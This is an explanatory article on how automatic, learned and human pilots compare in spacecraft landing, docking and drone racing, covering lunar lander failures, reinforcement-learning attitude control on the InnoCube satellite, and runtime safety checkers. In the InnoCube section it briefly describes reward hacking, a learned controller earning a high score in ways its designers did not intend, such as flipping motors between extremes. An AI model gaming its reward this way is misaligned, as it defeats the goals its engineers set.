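Fast algorithms matter because flight computers are slow. NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021 with a processor based on 20-year-old technology. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Masten Space Systems tested lossless convexification on a small rocket called Xombie, which flew a 750-metre sideways diversion before landing. Malyuta and colleagues write that SpaceX uses convex optimisation to land the Falcon 9, and they suspect its method is closely related to theirs.

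A pilot can land safely without solving any of these equations, as the Apollo crews did, but this takes more fuel. The Apollo landers carried a reserve to give the commander time to look for a clear spot.

### Docking

Docking leaves more room for error than landing, because a craft in orbit does not need its engine to stay up. If something looks wrong, the autopilot can usually stop, wait and try again.

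The autopilot must first measure where the ship is relative to the station, which is called relative navigation. Kurs, the system on Russia's Soyuz crew ships and Progress cargo ships, does this with radio signals exchanged between antennas on the ship and the station. The signals give the distance, closing speed and direction. Air & Space's *The Astronaut Question* describes two other methods. Europe's ATV cargo ship compared satellite-navigation readings from the two craft and used optical sensors called videometers at close range. Boeing planned for the capsule that became Starliner to turn on cameras and a laser rangefinder about 20 miles (32 kilometres) from the station, and to compare the camera images with a stored three-dimensional model of the station.

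Near the station, the ship has to stay inside an approach corridor, an imaginary cone that narrows towards the docking port. If the sides of the cone lie ten degrees from its centre line, a ship 200 metres out may be up to 35 metres off that line, and a ship 20 metres out may be up to 3.5 metres off. If the ship leaves the cone or closes in too fast, its software breaks off the approach.

Along the way, the ship stops at hold points, where the autopilot and the people watching check that everything works before the ship continues. SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule has paused about 400 metres below the station, then about 220 metres in front of the docking port, and again at 20 metres.

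Orbital mechanics makes the hold below the station fairly safe. Let x be a ship's height above the station and y its distance ahead, and let n be the rate at which the station circles the Earth, about 0.0011 radians per second. With the thrusters off, small movements follow these equations:

d²x/dt² = 3n²x + 2n(dy/dt)

d²y/dt² = −2n(dx/dt)

For a ship waiting 400 metres below the station, x is −400. The first equation then gives a downward acceleration of about 1.5 millimetres per second squared, so the ship has to keep thrusting gently upwards to stay in place. If its thrusters fail, it sinks away from the station and moves about 15 kilometres ahead after one orbit. Planners look for paths like this, on which a ship without thrust drifts clear. In an abort, the ship similarly fires its thrusters to back off and get onto a path that carries it away from the station.

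When the Kurs automatic docking system works, a Soyuz can fly from launch to docking with nobody touching the controls. Air & Space says the passengers "have only to open the hatch and float out". If Kurs fails, the crew can dock by hand. Progress cargo ships have no crew, so if Kurs fails on one of them, a cosmonaut inside the station steers it by remote control while watching video from the ship.

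Crew Dragon divides the work in a similar way. Before the capsule's first crewed flight in May 2020, its commander, Doug Hurley, told reporters that the job was "more of a monitor of all the systems" (Spaceflight Now, 2020). He compared the capsule with the Soyuz and thought this was the right way to fly in space. A few hours after launch, he prepared commands on the touchscreen to turn the capsule but did not send them. The flight plan included a second manual test near the station, less than an hour before the automatic docking.

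The crew can dock a Crew Dragon by hand. If the automatic system fails, they can use physical buttons to start the return to Earth and release the parachutes. Hurley's crewmate Bob Behnken said SpaceX had developed the touchscreen controls for flying near the station and that they might not suit a launch or re-entry. NASA waived part of its manual-control requirement for the capsule.

Space Shuttle crews did more by hand, but less than the Shuttle's reputation suggests. On a standard flight, they flew the last half-mile before docking and the last ten miles before landing, using guidance from sensors and computers for both.

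### Boosters, and a ship caught by its tower

The largest body of evidence on automatic landing comes from uncrewed boosters. Falcon 9 boosters had landed successfully 658 times by 9 September 2026 (Jin, 2026, *SpaceX превратила запуски и посадки ракет в рутину*). By October 2026, one booster had launched a record 37 times (Mogg, 2026, *SpaceX Just Proved Rocket Reuse Works Better Than Anyone Expected*), so it must have landed safely at least 36 times. No pilot has landed a rocket-powered craft nearly that often, and the only crewed landings on another world are Apollo's six.

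These landings are easier than many that a crew might face. SpaceX knows the exact position of the landing pad or ship, the booster can find its own position by satellite navigation, and engineers can study each returning booster before the next flight.

Starship, SpaceX's much larger rocket, is meant to return to its launch tower, where two mechanical arms close around it. SpaceX had caught three of its boosters this way by early 2025. On 14 November 2026 it caught the upper stage for the first time, after a 22.5-hour flight, according to *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time* (Boyle, 2026). The 52-metre ship had circled the Earth 14 times before re-entry.

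The booster from the same launch diverted itself on 13 November, minutes after liftoff, and came down in the Gulf instead of returning to the tower. Reports differ on why. *SpaceX Catches a Starship* (Smith, 2026) says that the guidance, navigation and control system found the booster in the wrong position. *What Elon Musk's SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions* (Greenwood, 2026) adds that its engines had stopped too soon. Boyle cites SpaceX as saying that the onboard system detected a fuel-system alarm. All three could be true, since a fuel problem might stop the engines early and leave the booster out of position, but SpaceX was still looking for the root cause.

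Whatever the cause, the autopilot lost the booster but protected the tower. It had only moments to respond, and it did what a careful pilot would have done. But a pilot aboard would have had a strong personal reason to try for the tower anyway.

In these flights, SpaceX's staff could decide whether a landing should go ahead, but they did not steer it. Fortune (2024) reported that a flight director had to decide in real time whether to attempt the first booster catch, in October 2024, or let the booster go into the water. During the November 2026 flight, controllers could have ended the mission early and sent the upper stage to an ocean splashdown, according to Cosmic Log's *Starship soars, but SpaceX misses out on booster catch* (2026).

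### Nine attempts at the Moon

Robotic lunar landers use much the same mathematics but have failed far more often. Between April 2023 and June 2025, nine tried to land or were preparing to. Three landed upright, three ended up on their side or nose, and three crashed.

| Lander | Date | Result | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hakuto-R 1 (ispace, Japan) | April 2023 | Crashed | Software settings |
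| Luna-25 (Russia) | August 2023 | Crashed before its descent | Software commands |
| Chandrayaan-3 (India) | August 2023 | Landed upright | None |
| SLIM (Japan) | January 2024 | Landed on its nose | Propulsion |
| Odysseus (Intuitive Machines, US) | February 2024 | Tipped over | Sensor, left disabled before launch |
| Chang'e-6 (China) | June 2024 | Landed upright | None |
| Blue Ghost 1 (Firefly, US) | March 2025 | Landed upright | None |
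| Athena (Intuitive Machines, US) | March 2025 | Tipped over | Sensors |
| Resilience (ispace, Japan) | June 2025 | Crashed | Sensor |

Investigators did not mainly blame the control law for any of the six failures. SLIM's control software coped rather well when one of the lander's two main engines lost most of its thrust about 50 metres up. The lander still came down gently on the other engine, about 55 metres from its target, but it was drifting sideways and toppled.

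Most of the problems arose earlier in the control loop, in the measurements. In *Landing is only the beginning*, Kelso (2026), a former Shuttle flight director, argues that a lander needs sensors whose coverage overlaps throughout the descent, and software that can recognise a bad reading and switch to another source. Kelso warns that two sensors with the same weakness give little protection. In the last tens of metres, dust kicked up by the exhaust can blind several sensors at once. The lander then has to rely on its inertial sensors, which track changes in motion but cannot remove errors that have already built up.

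### What a pilot aboard could have done

A pilot would probably have helped most on Hakuto-R 1. As the lander crossed a crater rim, the ground dropped away by about three kilometres and the radar altimeter's reading jumped. The radar was right, but the software treated the jump as a fault and ignored the radar from then on. The lander slowed to a near-hover at an estimated altitude of zero while it was still about five kilometres up, and fell when its fuel ran out. Anyone at a window would have seen that the ground was still far away. To catch this sort of disagreement, Apollo crews compared the radar's altitude with the computer's estimate before letting the computer use the radar.

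Saving Luna-25 would have taken even less skill. The engine was supposed to fire for 84 seconds to lower the orbit but ran for 127, because the unit that measured acceleration had not been switched on. A pilot with a stopwatch would have had 43 seconds to turn it off. A second, independent timer could have done the same and would have added much less weight than a pilot.

It is harder to judge whether a pilot would have helped when sensors failed. Odysseus landed without a working altimeter because nobody had released a safety switch on its laser rangefinders before launch. Engineers discovered this when the lander was in lunar orbit and sent up a software patch to use another laser, but the lander could not use that instrument's data either. A pilot might have noticed the sideways drift that helped to tip it over. On Resilience, the laser rangefinder gave no valid reading until the lander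 was less than 900 metres up and falling too fast. A pilot would have known that the reading was missing, but height is difficult to judge by eye because lunar craters come in all sizes. Athena came down near the south pole, where long shadows interfered with its cameras and would also have made the ground hard for a person to make out.

A pilot aboard SLIM would have had seconds to respond to the lost engine, and the software was already responding. A tenth lander, Astrobotic's Peregrine, never reached the Moon because it leaked propellant soon after its launch in January 2024, and skilled flying could not have made up for the loss.

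These were also small, fairly cheap craft with few backups. A lander built for people would carry more sensors and undergo more testing, so a crew would have to rescue it less often than these failures suggest. Human eyes don't guarantee a good landing either. Dust hid the surface from Apollo crews, and Apollo 15 landed straddling a crater rim, which tilted the lander and damaged its engine bell.

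People sometimes notice things that no sensor measures. Ken Bowersox, a former astronaut then working for SpaceX, told Air & Space about a Shuttle flight to repair the Hubble telescope. As the crew let air out of the airlock before a spacewalk, they saw the telescope's solar panels shaking. They closed the valve and the shaking stopped. The escaping air had been blowing on the panels, and the computer could not detect it.

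NASA has tried to combine automated hazard detection with astronauts' judgment in a landing aid called ALHAT. Its lasers are meant to spot a 30-centimetre obstacle from a kilometre away, which no astronaut could do, and its software marks patches of level ground without boulders or craters. The astronauts then choose a patch based on factors such as fuel, and either let the autopilot land there or take over by hand.

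## What learned controllers can do and how far they have flown

To build a learned controller, engineers write a simulator and a scoring rule, then run a program that trains the controller to steer by trial and error. By October 2026, researchers had reported two flights of such controllers in space, both on uncrewed vehicles. One controller pointed a small satellite in chosen directions, and the other moved a robot around inside the International Space Station.

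### Training by trial and error

Reinforcement learning treats flying as a series of decisions, perhaps one every second. At each step the controller receives a list of numbers called the state. For docking, Lu and colleagues use 13 numbers, as conventional docking software does: the ship's position and velocity relative to the port, its attitude error and its rotation-rate error. The controller responds with an action, here three components of force and three of torque. The simulator then calculates how the ship moves and returns a reward, a single number that scores the step.

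The rule that turns states into actions is the policy. It is usually a neural network, which is a formula with thousands of adjustable numbers called weights. Training looks for the weights that maximise

J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E means the average over many simulated flights. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.95 and the controller acts once a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for 60 per cent of its value, and a reward a minute away counts for about 5 per cent.

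Both space flights used versions of a training method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which works roughly like this:

1. The computer flies a batch of simulated missions with the current weights, adding some random variation to the commands.
2. It compares the rewards that followed each command with the total that a second network had predicted.
3. It adjusts the weights so that commands that beat the prediction become more likely and the others less likely. PPO limits the size of each adjustment, so one unlucky batch is unlikely to ruin the policy.
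4. It flies another batch with the new weights, and so on for millions of steps.

No simulator matches the real craft exactly, so engineers vary the simulated craft from one practice flight to the next. A policy that can handle thousands of slightly different craft has a better chance of controlling the real one. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues did this for InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite from two German universities (*LeLaR*, 2025). They varied its resistance to turning by up to 15 per cent about each axis, started some flights with the satellite already rotating, and made the simulated sensors 20 per cent noisier than the real ones had been in a vacuum chamber. The last round of training ran for a billion one-second steps, or about 32 years of simulated flight.

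### A reward for pointing

InnoCube's controller had to turn the satellite to a target attitude and hold it there. The reward measures the remaining error as

e = 1 − |q₀|

where q₀ is the first number of the quaternion that describes the turn still to be made. On target, e is zero. It is 0.000038 when the satellite is one degree away and 0.29 when it is 90 degrees away. In the original version, the main part of the reward for each second depends on which of these cases applies:

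- Within about one degree of the target: 1 + 1/(w + 0.1), where w is the rotation rate.
- Farther away, but closer than a second ago: exp(−e/0.14).
- Moving away, but by less than in the previous second: 0.1 exp(−Δ/0.14) − 1, where Δ is the increase in e.
- Anything else: exp(−e/0.14) − 2.

The formula then subtracts w and a tenth of e. Before these deductions, a satellite turning towards its target earns 0.12 points at 90 degrees and 0.97 at ten degrees. A satellite at ten degrees that is turning away at increasing speed loses about one point. At rest on the target, it earns 11 points every second, so training favours policies that stop there over those that swing past it.

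Every choice in this formula affects how the satellite flies. After launch the operators set stricter safety limits, so Djebko and colleagues added a penalty for rotating faster than ten degrees per second. They also penalised abrupt changes of command, because they were worried that the policy might flip the motors rapidly between extremes to earn a high score. Earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. In landing, too, Lu and colleagues report that a learned policy's fuel use depends on how engineers shape the reward.

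### A fast answer, and a kind of memory

A learned controller does most of its computing before the flight. A conventional lander's guidance software searches for a good path during the descent, whereas a trained network only has to put the current state through a fixed formula. In *Comparing Behavioural Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Guidance and Control Networks*, Holt, Origer and Izzo (2025) used networks with about 2,500 weights to steer simulated transfers between planets and landings on an asteroid and a comet. Such a network needs only about 2,500 multiplications to produce a command.

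This speed matters less where a good optimiser already exists, as in lunar landing, which convex methods already plan quickly. It helps more when the optimiser is slow or sometimes fails to find an answer. Engineers can also combine a learned policy with an optimiser. In one study in Lu and colleagues' review, a learned policy produced a rough path between two orbits near the Moon, and a conventional solver used it as its first guess. The solver finished sooner than it did from random guesses and still enforced the conditions for an optimal path.

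In behavioural cloning, engineers solve many trajectories with an optimiser and train a network to copy them. Holt and colleagues compared this with reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, on four problems. In simulated flights without random disturbances, the cloned networks followed the optimal path more closely. The networks trained by reinforcement learning coped better with disturbances and sometimes found better paths than the optimiser's examples. Networks trained by reinforcement learning have also beaten champion drone racers, but Holt and colleagues point out that spacecraft meet fewer disturbances than drones and move much more predictably, which favours the older methods.

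Adapting to damage may be a better reason to use learning. Suppose a lander's mass has changed or one of its engines has failed, and no sensor reports it. A controller that receives only the current position and speed cannot detect the problem, but one that also tracks the effects of its recent commands could. If a command that should slow the craft by two metres per second every second slows it by only one, the craft is either twice as heavy as expected or has lost half its thrust. In both cases the controller needs to command twice as much thrust, if the engines can supply it.

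A recurrent network keeps a running summary of recent observations and commands, so training can produce a policy that makes such corrections. Lu and colleagues simulated landings on Mars with random engine failures and on asteroids with unknown forces. They report that recurrent policies did better than policies without memory when the changes were severe. During flight, only the running summary changes, and the weights stay fixed. Retraining a controller in flight is riskier, because an update could damage abilities that engineers have already tested.

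Conventional control can adapt too. Engineers have long written software that estimates a craft's mass or detects a weak thruster and then adjusts the commands. With a recurrent network, they have to include a good range of faults in the simulator instead of specifying each fault and its correction.

### A satellite turned by a neural network

InnoCube turns by speeding up or slowing down three small motor-driven wheels, which makes the satellite rotate in the opposite direction. Its learned controller takes in 39 numbers and outputs three torque commands. The inputs include two successive snapshots of the satellite's motion and the last commands to the wheels, which give the controller a very short memory. The network fits in a 105-kilobyte file, and the satellite's 40-megahertz processor runs it once a second, taking 38 milliseconds each time.

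Djebko and colleagues first tested the controller in orbit on 30 October 2025, when it brought the satellite to its target in 114 seconds. After they retrained it for the stricter safety limits, it made seven turns in a row on 17 December. To pass, the satellite had to come within one degree of the target on all three axes and stay there for at least 15 seconds. It passed all seven times, taking between 44 and 96 seconds to settle. Six of the turns were identical 120-degree rotations that had taken 36 to 38 seconds in simulation, so the satellite usually settled much more slowly in orbit.

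InnoCube's standard controller, a proportional-derivative controller that sets the torque from the pointing error and the rotation rate, met the same criterion in three of seven turns. It passed all seven only when the researchers relaxed the limit to 1.8 degrees. On a sequence of six different turns, the learned controller succeeded in all six and the standard controller in two.

These scores are poor evidence that learning beats conventional control, and Djebko and colleagues call the standard controller's results a contextual reference. Engineers had tuned that controller by hand for a mission that never required pointing to better than 17 degrees, and did not retune it after launch. The network was trained specifically to get within one degree. A conventional controller tuned for the same goal might have done as well. The standard controller also moved the satellite more smoothly.

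InnoCube has no star tracker, so in these tests the software estimated the satellite's attitude by adding up gyroscope readings. Any drift in the gyroscope would have gone unnoticed, so the trials tested how well the controllers steered to an estimated attitude, but not how accurately the satellite pointed in space.

More impressively, the network coped with faulty wheels. Some wheels ignored commands for up to 20 seconds after the computer switched them on. At low speeds they sometimes stopped responding, and one speed reading jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute although the wheel's speed had not changed. The simulator included none of these faults, but training on randomised simulations still prepared the network for some of them. On 8 December, one wheel twice failed to respond for several seconds, and the satellite took 132 seconds to settle but reached its target.

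### A robot inside the space station

In the other flight, on 27 May 2025, a team from the US Naval Research Laboratory used a learned policy to fly Astrobee in all six degrees of freedom. Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres wide that moves through the station's air with electric fans. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)*, describe replacing only the control law in the robot's software. Cameras and navigation software still estimated its position, and the allocation software still turned the required force and torque into fan commands.

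The policy received the robot's position and attitude errors and its rates of movement and rotation. Training rewarded it for reducing the errors and penalized it for moving fast. The team then tested the trained policy in NASA's Astrobee simulator and on a ground copy of the robot that floated on air above a granite table.

The robot attempted eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes on the station. It undocked, turned 20 degrees one way and then back, moved half a metre and lined up with its dock. The first attempt to redock failed. The robot's software detected that the position error had passed a set limit, switched from the learned policy to the standard controller and held the robot still. A human operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded while the radio link was down. Chapin and colleagues could not establish what went wrong, but suspect that the robot's position estimate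 was off because the station had moved.

In this failure, conventional software took over the steering. A person decided whether to try again, but nobody steered the robot manually. The robot was small and slow, and it could safely stop in mid-air while people decided what to do. A capsule with a failing thruster close to a station might not be able to stop safely.

On undocking, the learned policy stayed within the robot's accepted limits but followed the path less precisely than the standard controller did in an ideal simulation. Chapin and colleagues mainly wanted to save preparation time. They write that a skilled operator needs hours or days to prepare and check a single robotic operation for a planned satellite-servicing craft, and they hope to train new behaviours in minutes to hours. Engineers can analyse a classical controller mathematically, but the team says that learned ones still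 lack equally strong verification. Long checks could therefore cancel out the time saved in training.

### Two flights and 203 papers

Lu and colleagues sorted the 203 papers in their review by how the researchers had tested their policies. They listed each paper once, under flight if its policy had flown, even if it had also been tested in other ways.

| Main form of testing | Papers |
|---|---|
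| In orbit | 3 |
| Physical testbed on the ground | 4 |
| Real hardware connected to a simulation | 5 |
| Flight processor or flight software | 2 |
| Simulation with many random variations or unfamiliar conditions | 52 |
| Detailed simulation | 6 |
| Simplified or unspecified simulation, and other cases | 131 |

The three papers on tests in orbit cover only two flights, because two of them describe the Astrobee experiment. In an earlier European project, engineers uploaded software for a learned attitude controller to the satellite OPS-SAT and tested its connections, but the controller never steered the satellite. In the six groups of tasks that Lu and colleagues examined, from attitude control to satellite formations, most of the evidence still comes from simulation.

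Even in simulation, classical methods outperform learned controllers in some comparisons. For a satellite holding its place in a constellation, an optimiser used less fuel than a learned policy in every type of correction tested, though in one type it sometimes failed to find a solution, while the policy always found one. In a study of how to plan a path around a spacecraft to inspect it, a conventional planner found better trade-offs than reinforcement learning, although the learned policy could react during the flight with little computing. In simulated landings, a separate navigation filter performed better than a network that had learned navigation and control together.

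The result of a comparison also depends on how much effort the researchers put into the conventional method. One learned policy turned spacecraft of widely varying mass slightly better than a classical controller with a single setting for every mass, but only about as well as one that engineers had tuned separately for each mass. In a study of rocket landings, a learned policy outperformed a conventional tracking controller that the researchers had designed around a single planned path, without allowing for uncertainty.

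Many of the more successful systems combine learned and conventional control, which makes it harder to tell how much the learning contributed. In one simulation, a learned component adjusted a conventional controller after the spacecraft captured a target. When the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, they found that most of the performance came from the conventional controller.

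### Keeping a network within limits

Engineers have several ways to discourage a learned controller from doing something dangerous, and some are much weaker than others. A penalty in the reward lowers the controller's score for a violation during training but doesn't rule violations out. A limit on the average number of violations still allows a bad one on a particular flight. For example, researchers trained a simulated satellite to turn without pointing at a forbidden patch of sky, and it still broke the rule in some tests. If the controller chooses from a short list of actions, software can remove dangerous ones, but only those an engineer thought to forbid.

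In runtime assurance, a separate program checks each command during flight and overrides any that would break a safety limit. On InnoCube, Djebko and colleagues used a monitor called the Safety Cage, which was set to switch off the controller if the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second or a wheel spun too fast. It never had to intervene. Switching off was a safe response because InnoCube's solar panels supply enough power even while it tumbles. A lander can't safely switch off its controller during descent, so it needs a backup that can take over flying.

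Another type of checker changes a command as little as possible. It often uses a control barrier function, which is a number h that stays at or above zero as long as the craft is safe. Suppose that a ship is approaching a docking port in a straight line and that engineers allow a closing speed of 0.1 metres per second at contact, plus 0.002 for every metre still to go. With distance d and closing speed v, the safety margin is

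h = 0.1 + 0.002d − v

If the thrusters accelerate the ship towards the port at a rate a, the margin changes at a rate of −0.002v − a. (This leaves out the small effects of orbital motion.) The checker requires that

−0.002v − a + 0.1h ≥ 0

which is the same as

a ≤ 0.1h − 0.002v

The margin can therefore shrink no faster than a tenth of its current size per second, so it can approach zero but not pass it.

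At 50 metres the speed limit is 0.2 metres per second. If the ship is closing at 0.19, its margin is 0.01, and the inequality allows an acceleration of at most 0.00062 metres per second squared. If the network commands 0.005, the checker reduces it to 0.00062. The checker leaves a braking command unchanged. When the ship reaches the speed limit, the margin is zero and the inequality requires braking at 0.0004 metres per second squared, the rate at which the limit is falling.

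This gives a mathematical guarantee without anyone having to understand the network, but only under certain conditions. The ship must start within the limit, and its thrusters must be able to brake as hard as the inequality requires, which a thruster failure could prevent. The equations must describe the ship's motion accurately, and the computer must check often enough. Lu and colleagues note that in one inspection study, the guarantee held only at the moments when the computer checked, not in between. This simple form of the inequality suits speed limits better than forbidden zones, because thrust changes speed directly but takes time to change position. Keeping a ship out of a zone therefore requires a more complicated inequality.

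The checker also relies on the navigation software for d and v. If that software overestimates the distance to the port by ten metres, the checker will enforce the wrong speed limit. A barrier function would not have saved the lunar lander Hakuto-R 1, because it would have used the same wrong altitude as the rest of the software.

### Outside the training range

Neural networks tend to do well on cases that lie between their training examples and badly on cases beyond them. Djebko and colleagues give this as a reason for varying the simulations so widely. A conventional controller can also fail in conditions its designers did not expect, but engineers can often calculate from its equations roughly where it will fail, whereas with a network they usually have to find out by testing.

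The results so far are mixed. InnoCube's controller handled wheel faults that were not in its simulator, and other researchers have tested policies on simulated spacecraft of a kind not used in training. In a simulated flight to Mars, a policy generally coped when the engine missed one planned period of thrust, but did worse when the engine missed several in a row. A robot arm trained to reach a fixed target could also reach a moving one, though less often when the target moved faster. In simulated re-entries, training on varied conditions helped a learned controller within the range it had practised, but a hybrid of learned and conventional controllers did better outside that range.

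Random variation also gives no assurance about the worst case. Training usually maximises average reward, so a policy can score well overall and still fail badly on a rare combination of faults. A crew would care most about those rare combinations. Some methods optimise for the worst case within a defined set of possibilities, but Lu and colleagues found no explicit use of them in the papers they selected.

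### Language models as pilots

Researchers have also tried large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as spacecraft pilots. Most of this work uses *Kerbal Space Program*, a video game in which players build rockets and fly them under fairly realistic orbital mechanics. *Large Language Models as Autonomous Spacecraft Operators in Kerbal Space Program* (Carrasco, Rodriguez-Fernandez and Linares, 2025) describes an entry in a contest for programs that manoeuvre satellites near others that do not cooperate. The team gave a language model written instructions and worked examples, and also trained it further on the task. Their entry finished second. A model trained mainly on text can therefore produce useful steering commands, but the contest compared programs in a game and did not include astronauts or real flight software.

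More recent tests involve longer tasks. In the Kerbal missions of Vals AI's *time horizon index*, which has tested models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, an AI agent has to reach other worlds in the game. A referee program gives partial credit for steps such as entering orbit around the target, landing, taking off again and surviving re-entry at the home planet. The early missions need only one rocket, but later ones may require several launches, separate landers and tankers, and docking and refuelling in orbit. An agent can fail because it designed a poor rocket or carried too little fuel, so the score measures engineering and planning as well as piloting.

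Size is an obstacle to putting a language model directly in a spacecraft's control loop. Even a small one, with a billion weights, needs about a gigabyte of memory, roughly 4,000 times as much as InnoCube's control computer has. A crewed ship could carry a larger computer, but a network of a few thousand weights can make steady corrections every second with less computation and is easier to test.

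Language models may be more useful for interpreting what people want. *OrbitTAMP* (2026) describes a system that turns a written request into a sequence of tasks and then into a trajectory for approaching another spacecraft. The paper looks for two kinds of mistake in particular. The model may produce a plan that the rest of the software cannot read, or a valid plan for something the person did not mean. The second mistake is harder to catch automatically, because a trajectory to the wrong place can satisfy every safety limit.

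Other researchers use language models only on the ground. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), a model proposes and runs experiments to improve a controller but never commands a vehicle. Reinforcement learning can give quite different results when only the random starting numbers change, so the system measures that variation before it accepts an improvement. It then repeats the experiment with new random numbers and removes the model's changes one at a time to see which helped.

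*Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) replaces this statistical check with a mathematical one. A search sets 15 numbers in a control law for turning a spacecraft to a chosen attitude and in the law's certificate. The certificate is a formula for a quantity that is positive away from the target attitude and falls as the spacecraft approaches it. The researchers then prove the best results in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs. The language model stays on the ground, and the spacecraft flies with an ordinary control law that engineers can read.

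## How well people fly compared with machines

A pilot flying by hand does the same job as a control law, so engineers can model the pilot as an equation in the control loop. The pilot's main weakness in this model is delay, which matters a great deal in a drone race but hardly at all in a normal docking.

### The pilot as an equation

The standard equation is the crossover model, which the engineers Duane McRuer and Ezra Krendel set out in *AGARD AG 188*, a 1974 report for NATO:

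Y_p Y_c = ω_c e^(−τs) / s

Y_p describes how the pilot responds to an error, and Y_c how the craft responds to the pilot. Dividing by s means that corrections add up over time (engineers call this an integrator), and the exponential term stands for a delay of τ seconds. For an error e, the model amounts to

de/dt = −ω_c e(t − τ)

The error shrinks at a speed equal to its size τ seconds earlier multiplied by the crossover frequency, ω_c, which measures how quickly the pilot corrects. For example, if the delay τ is 0.25 seconds, the crossover frequency is 3 radians per second and the craft is 10 centimetres off its line, the pilot will be closing the gap at 30 centimetres per second a quarter of a second later.

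The formula covers pilot and craft together because people change how they fly to suit the craft. With rate command, the stick sets how fast the craft rotates. The craft then behaves like an integrator, so the pilot only has to push in proportion to the error. With direct command, the stick sets an acceleration, and the pilot must also react to how fast the error is changing. McRuer and Krendel's examples include an unstable craft whose error would double every 0.35 seconds if the pilot let go.

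The delay includes more than thinking time. In *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020), it covers lags in the nerves and muscles as well as delays in transmission. A late correction can push the wrong way. Suppose that the craft sways from side to side, and count one full sway as 360 degrees. A correction that lags by 180 degrees adds to the sway instead of reducing it. The integrator accounts for 90 degrees of lag and the delay for the rest, so the amount to spare, called the phase margin, is

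phase margin = 90° − 57.3° × ω_c τ

In the example, ω_c τ is 0.75, the delay uses up 43 degrees, and the margin is 47 degrees. The swaying dies out.

If a slow display or a radio link adds 0.27 seconds, the total delay is 0.52 seconds, the margin is zero, and the craft keeps swaying, about once every two seconds. Any further delay makes the swaying grow. The pilot can restore the margin by correcting more gently, but errors then last longer. Someone on Earth steering a lander near the Moon would wait about 2.6 seconds for a signal to go there and back. That person would have to correct errors about eleven times more slowly than a pilot aboard to keep a margin of 47 degrees.

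MathWorks, whose engineering software includes the model, warns that it holds only near the crossover frequency and does not apply when the target jumps suddenly. The model describes how a person makes steady small corrections, not how they decide what to do.

Computers respond with much shorter delays than human pilots. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports a delay of 40 milliseconds for its self-flying drone and an average of 220 milliseconds for expert human pilots. With the same phase margin, the drone's computer could correct errors five and a half times as fast.

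### The spinning dock in Interstellar

Cooper's docking in *Interstellar* shows where this difference in delay would matter. The damaged ship spins about 67 times a minute, or 402 degrees a second. In a quarter of a second it turns about 100 degrees, so a pilot following a point on its rim by eye would always be more than a quarter of a turn behind.

The docking port is at the hub of the ring-shaped ship, on the axis of the spin, so Cooper does not have to chase it. He can stop in front of the port, line up with the axis and roll his own craft until the port appears to stand still. A person could do this by eye. If his roll rate is one per cent too low, the port seems to turn at four degrees a second, or one degree during his reaction time. Once the spins match, he can control the closing speed by hand, since spinning doesn't affect motion along the axis.

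Correcting sideways errors in a spinning craft takes a computer. The thrusters turn with the craft, so one that points the right way now will point elsewhere a moment later. If Cooper is half a metre off the axis, the port appears to circle his craft's nose 67 times a minute. If he fires a quarter of a second late, the push is 100 degrees off, which is slightly away from the port. Holding the stick over doesn't help, because the pushes cancel out over each full turn. A computer with a delay of 40 milliseconds would be 16 degrees off, and 96 per cent of its push would act in the right direction. It could also measure the spin and aim ahead, which would remove most of the remaining error.

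A pilot flying this by hand would therefore have to line up almost perfectly before starting to spin. The spin would also strain the pilot's body. One metre from the axis, the outward force is about five times normal gravity, so Cooper is wise to tell his robot to take the controls if he blacks out. In a real ship, software would handle the sideways corrections, and the pilot could set the roll and the closing speed and decide whether to make the attempt.

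### Racing drones against champions

Most direct contests between human and machine pilots use racing drones, small craft with four propellers that fly through a course of square gates. The human pilots stand on the ground and wear goggles that show video from the drone's camera. At 28 metres per second, the top speed in one of these races, a drone travels about six metres in the time an expert takes to react and about one metre in the time a computer takes. A capsule approaching a station at about 3 centimetres per second moves less than a centimetre in either case, so quick reactions matter far more in racing than in docking.

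Kaufmann and colleagues' drone, Swift, raced against three human champions, who had a week to practise on the track. A neural network steered it using only the camera and inertial sensors on board. Swift won 15 of the 25 races and set the fastest time by half a second. It took off 120 milliseconds sooner than the humans on average and turned more tightly, although they were faster on some stretches. Of its ten defeats, four came from hitting the other drone, four from hitting a gate, and two from flying too slowly.

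Swift's designers had improved their simulator with measurements from motion-capture cameras around the same track. The organisers of a tournament in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 ruled this out, allowing only one camera and inertial sensors on each drone and not letting teams measure the track precisely. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) describes the winning drone, from Delft University of Technology. Its neural network has three layers of 64 neurons and commands the motors directly, 500 times a second. Researchers first developed this type of network for landing spacecraft.

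The Delft drone beat three world-champion pilots in a row. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* that it was the first AI-controlled drone to beat a human pilot in an international competition. It completed the two laps in 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 in the semi-final, and both opponents failed to finish. Neither side recorded a time in the final. Two other teams' drones failed to finish their quarter-finals, and their human opponents won in 23 and 24 seconds.

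A human won the next tournament. In January 2026 MinChan Kim, a world champion from South Korea, raced against a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute that had just set the fastest lap of the event. The best-of-nine match, organised by A2RL, was tied at four wins each. In the last heat, the drone clipped a gate and could not recover.

*On Your Own* (Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues, 2025) reports earlier tests in which Kim raced the institute's drones on two tracks. Motion-capture cameras surrounded one track, where the team had developed the drone. The other track was in a hangar without such cameras. In the results below, the drone used only its own sensors.

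| Track | Pilot | Average lap | Best lap | Laps | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With motion-capture cameras | Kim | 4.71 s | 3.84 s | 196 | 5 |
| With motion-capture cameras | Drone | 4.65 s | 4.40 s | 6 | 0 |
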